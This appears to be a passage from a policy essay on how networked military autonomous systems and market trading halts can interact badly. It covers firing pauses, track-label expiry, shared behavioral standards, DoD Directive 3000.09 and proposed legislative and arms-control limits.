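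A forced pause cuts the gain to zero while it lasts. For example, the node could ignore changes in the threat level for one minute after a sharp rise. But if the false tracks are still there after that minute, the climb resumes.

### A pause before firing

The joint command could also make the battery wait 12 seconds, or three turns of the radar, between receiving an order and firing. During the wait, the network would query IFF again and check the track against new echoes. Suppose that 60 percent of wrong orders come from brief problems that clear up in that time, such as a lost reply, and 40 percent come from lasting ones, such as a broken IFF set.

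Suppose a real cruise missile appears 20 kilometers away. The crew needs 20 of the 74 seconds available to identify it and order a shot. Each shot takes 25 seconds, including the time to see whether it hit, and succeeds 80 percent of the time.

| | No pause | 12-second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds left for shooting | 54 | 42 |
| Shots possible | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that the missile gets through | 4% | 20% |
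| Mistaken shots per 100 wrong orders | 100 | 40 |

The pause prevents 0.6 mistaken shots per wrong order and lets 0.16 more missiles through per missile fired at the force. If a missile hit and a lost aircraft are equally bad, the pause is worthwhile when there is more than about one wrong order for every four missiles. If a missile hit is ten times as bad, there have to be nearly three wrong orders per missile for the pause to be worthwhile. The right setting therefore depends on the mix of objects in the air, which can change within an hour.

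A better rule would apply the pause only when there is time for it. The crew needs 82 seconds to identify a missile, pause and fire twice, and the missile covers 22 kilometers in that time. If the battery pauses only for objects that first appear more than 22 kilometers away, it keeps its second shot. However, the rule would not protect friendly aircraft that first appear closer, and the missing track data that cause mistakes may also delay when an aircraft first appears.

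### Letting old information expire

Circular reporting can make a wrong label persist indefinitely. An expiry time prevents this if it runs from the last sensor measurement, not the last message. With a limit of 12 seconds, a hostile label disappears after three radar turns without an echo, however many times the network has repeated it. This requires an origin tag on each message, and a message without one should not delay a track's expiry.

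Real missiles can lose their labels too. If the radar misses one echo in five, and the misses are independent, a missile has about a 10 percent chance of going three consecutive turns without an echo during its last 74 seconds. Extending the limit to 20 seconds reduces the chance to about 0.4 percent, but wrong labels also last eight seconds longer.

The two rules interfere with each other. Suppose the commander orders the battery to fire at a missile, and the radar misses the next three echoes. The label expires after 12 seconds, just as the pause ends. Four seconds later the radar finds the missile, the node labels it again, and the battery begins a new pause. The battery is ready to fire 28 seconds after the order instead of 12, and the missile has traveled 7.6 kilometers. Testing the pause with steady tracks would not reveal this delay, nor would testing the expiry rule without the battery.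 A simple fix would be for the battery to count the time it has already waited toward the new pause, but the joint command owns the expiry rule and the army owns the battery.

### The market halts of August 24, 2015

Stock exchanges had a similar problem on a much larger scale. After the 2010 flash crash, they introduced automatic trading halts for individual stocks, starting with a pilot that June. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) *Investor Bulletin* describes the successor, Limit Up-Limit Down, which the SEC approved on May 31, 2012. It prevents trades outside a band around a security's recent average price. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for at least five minutes.

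On August 24, 2015, fears about the Chinese economy brought heavy selling as the markets opened. One safeguard let the New York Stock Exchange delay a stock's opening when orders were badly out of balance. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards delayed opening trades on the exchange for nearly half the securities held by exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which own a basket of securities but trade like a single stock.

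Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings, but without current stock prices they had trouble telling what a fund was worth, and they could not sell stocks that were not trading. Fund prices plunged and quickly set off the second safeguard. Trading was halted 1,278 times that day. Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said some funds appeared to have traded far below the value of their assets, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

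Reports differ on how the halts were distributed. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 to 327 exchange-traded products, a category that includes ETFs. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate of more than 1,000 fund halts, about 85 percent of the total. Eighty-five percent of 1,278 is 1,086, which fits the commissioner's estimate, and the remaining 190 or so halts were probably in ordinary stocks. In that case, each affected fund stopped trading more than three times on average, so one pause was often not enough for its price to settle.

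The delayed openings cannot explain all the volatility. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although its stocks trade on Nasdaq and did not depend on the New York exchange to open. The halts may also have prevented worse trades. Still, a halt is meant to give buyers time to return, so it works poorly if they are waiting for prices that another safeguard is delaying.

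SEC staff published a research note on the episode that December, which the law firm Katten says examined the exchanges' lack of a uniform approach. By the following summer the exchanges were working to harmonize their halts, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). Under the revised rules, other exchanges wait for a security's main exchange to reopen trading. If buyers and sellers still cannot agree on a price within the permitted range, the main exchange extends the halt and widens the range.

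### Common rules of behavior

Military systems from different makers need shared rules of behavior as well as shared message formats. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025) proposes behavioral standards for autonomous systems, comparable to the procedures that human operators learn. These standards would cover, for example, how two systems automatically keep out of each other's way and line of fire.

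CNAS gives a fictional example in which a commander sends two loitering munitions from different manufacturers, drones that search for a target and then crash into it, to strike a suspected tank. One identifies an enemy tank and the other a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming prevents them from contacting a person, and their batteries are running low. They can exchange messages with each other but have no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

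Suppose two munitions each mistake 5 percent of friendly vehicles for enemies and recognize 90 percent of enemy tanks, with independent errors. If they strike only when both identify a vehicle as an enemy, they attack 0.25 percent of friendly vehicles and 81 percent of tanks. If one identification is enough, they attack 9.75 percent of friendly vehicles and 99 percent of tanks. Either rule could be reasonable, depending on who is nearby. Without a shared rule, each munition decides separately, and a single munition might strike without disabling the tank.

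Airliners already use a behavioral standard. When two are on a collision course, their warning units coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, both units worked, but an air traffic controller told one crew to descend when its unit was instructing it to climb. That crew obeyed the controller, the other descended as its unit instructed, and the planes collided, killing 71 people. The standard had coordinated the two units but had not made it clear enough to every crew that the unit's instructions took precedence over the controller's.

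Common rules have other drawbacks. An enemy who learns them can predict how a whole force will behave, and a mistake in a shared rule becomes a common-cause failure. Someone also has to be responsible for the rules. CNAS wants the military services to give leaders responsibility for making autonomous systems work together, and testing authorities to certify that they do. The Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs under one headquarters, with an initial capability due by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement that emphasizes building cheap unmanned systems quickly. A command like this could take responsibility for common rules, but that mission statement doesn't clearly assign it this role.

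### Freezing the configuration

A network can also block configurations that nobody has tested. Each system reports its software version when it connects, and the network checks the combination of versions against an approved list. If the combination isn't listed, the network might still display tracks from the connecting system but not let them trigger a shot.

In the invented chain, integrated tests take eight weeks and the owners make about 20 software changes a year. If the tests run back to back, each has to cover about three changes. An update waits an average of four weeks for the next test to begin and another eight for the report. Those twelve weeks are a long time to wait for a fix to a new kind of jamming, and an enemy can use them to study the unchanged network. Commanders will want an emergency exception, which they are most likely to use during a war.

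The approved list also has to include damaged versions of the network. Otherwise, a battery that loses one link could lose its other links too, because its configuration is no longer on the list. It would then have to identify aircraft alone, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It is partly meant to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attack within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or ask its operator before continuing. The directive does not set numerical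 limits on the time or area.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approvals if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures put it outside the earlier approval. The department must also monitor whether changes in a weapon or its environment require further tests.

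The invented chain could avoid much of this scrutiny. Operator-supervised defenses are exempt from the senior review if they protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. The exemption includes networked defenses, though all exempt weapons still need testing and ordinary approval. It makes sense because these defenses have to work fast, but the Patriot systems that shot down friendly aircraft were defenses of this general kind.

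The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, probably including the decision aid and the fusion node. Retraining the radar classifier tripled the node's false-hostile rate for friendly aircraft with failed IFF sets, but would therefore not clearly require a new review of the battery. An official who knew about the retraining could argue that it had changed the battery's operating environment. The directive excludes cyber capabilities too, where the flash war argument is strongest.

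CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring most of the invented chain under one review, but every update could then be a reason to repeat the review. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called that extension a "big change".

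The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but by early December there was no clear public sign that a new version had replaced it. In June, Senator Gallego's office (2026) published a letter asking how the update would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from attacking American troops.

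Congress may also write parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defense bill, which would make the existing review process a legal requirement. The draft would also require ways for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. It includes a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could be especially useful for interactions because near misses are more common than shootdowns and may involve the same combination of faults. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such protections in the final bill.

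*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a Pentagon memo meant to speed up the lengthy approval process for weapons that destroy drones. Slow approval can lead to deaths when drones are already attacking. But these weapons also have to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones in a crowded sky, and faster approval leaves less time to test them with the rest of the network.

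### Limits that an opponent does not share

A force can change only its own half of a feedback loop with an opponent. Suppose each step up by Blue makes Red's software respond with 0.8 of a step, and each step up by Red makes Blue respond with two, so the loop gain is 1.6. Red can stabilize the loop alone by reducing its response below 0.5, but only if it knows Blue's figure, which may change with Blue's next update. A fixed ceiling, like the officer's approval in the alert example, works without knowing Blue's figure, but it does not stop Blue from firing.

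No binding international standards govern how states design, test or deploy military AI, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds that policymakers may resist limiting only their own side for fear of losing an advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. Even a treaty requiring each weapon to pass strict tests would not cover how two sides' weapons respond to each other.

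Shared limits would work best if each side could check them without inspecting the other's software. A promise to wait ten seconds before returning fire is hard to verify in peacetime, and a software update could remove the delay overnight. Distance is easier to observe. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would stay far enough apart to avoid collisions and would not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other. Crews could see whether the other side complied.

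A similar agreement could cover autonomous craft. If a person needs two minutes to understand an encounter, small drones that fly at 30 meters per second would have to stay at least 3.6 kilometers from the other side's forces. Radar could confirm this if it can detect drones that small. The two sides would also need agreed signals for a malfunction, and a channel through which officers could order both forces to back away together. The agreement could help in peacetime or a crisis, but once the two sides are fighting, neither has much reason to keep its distance.
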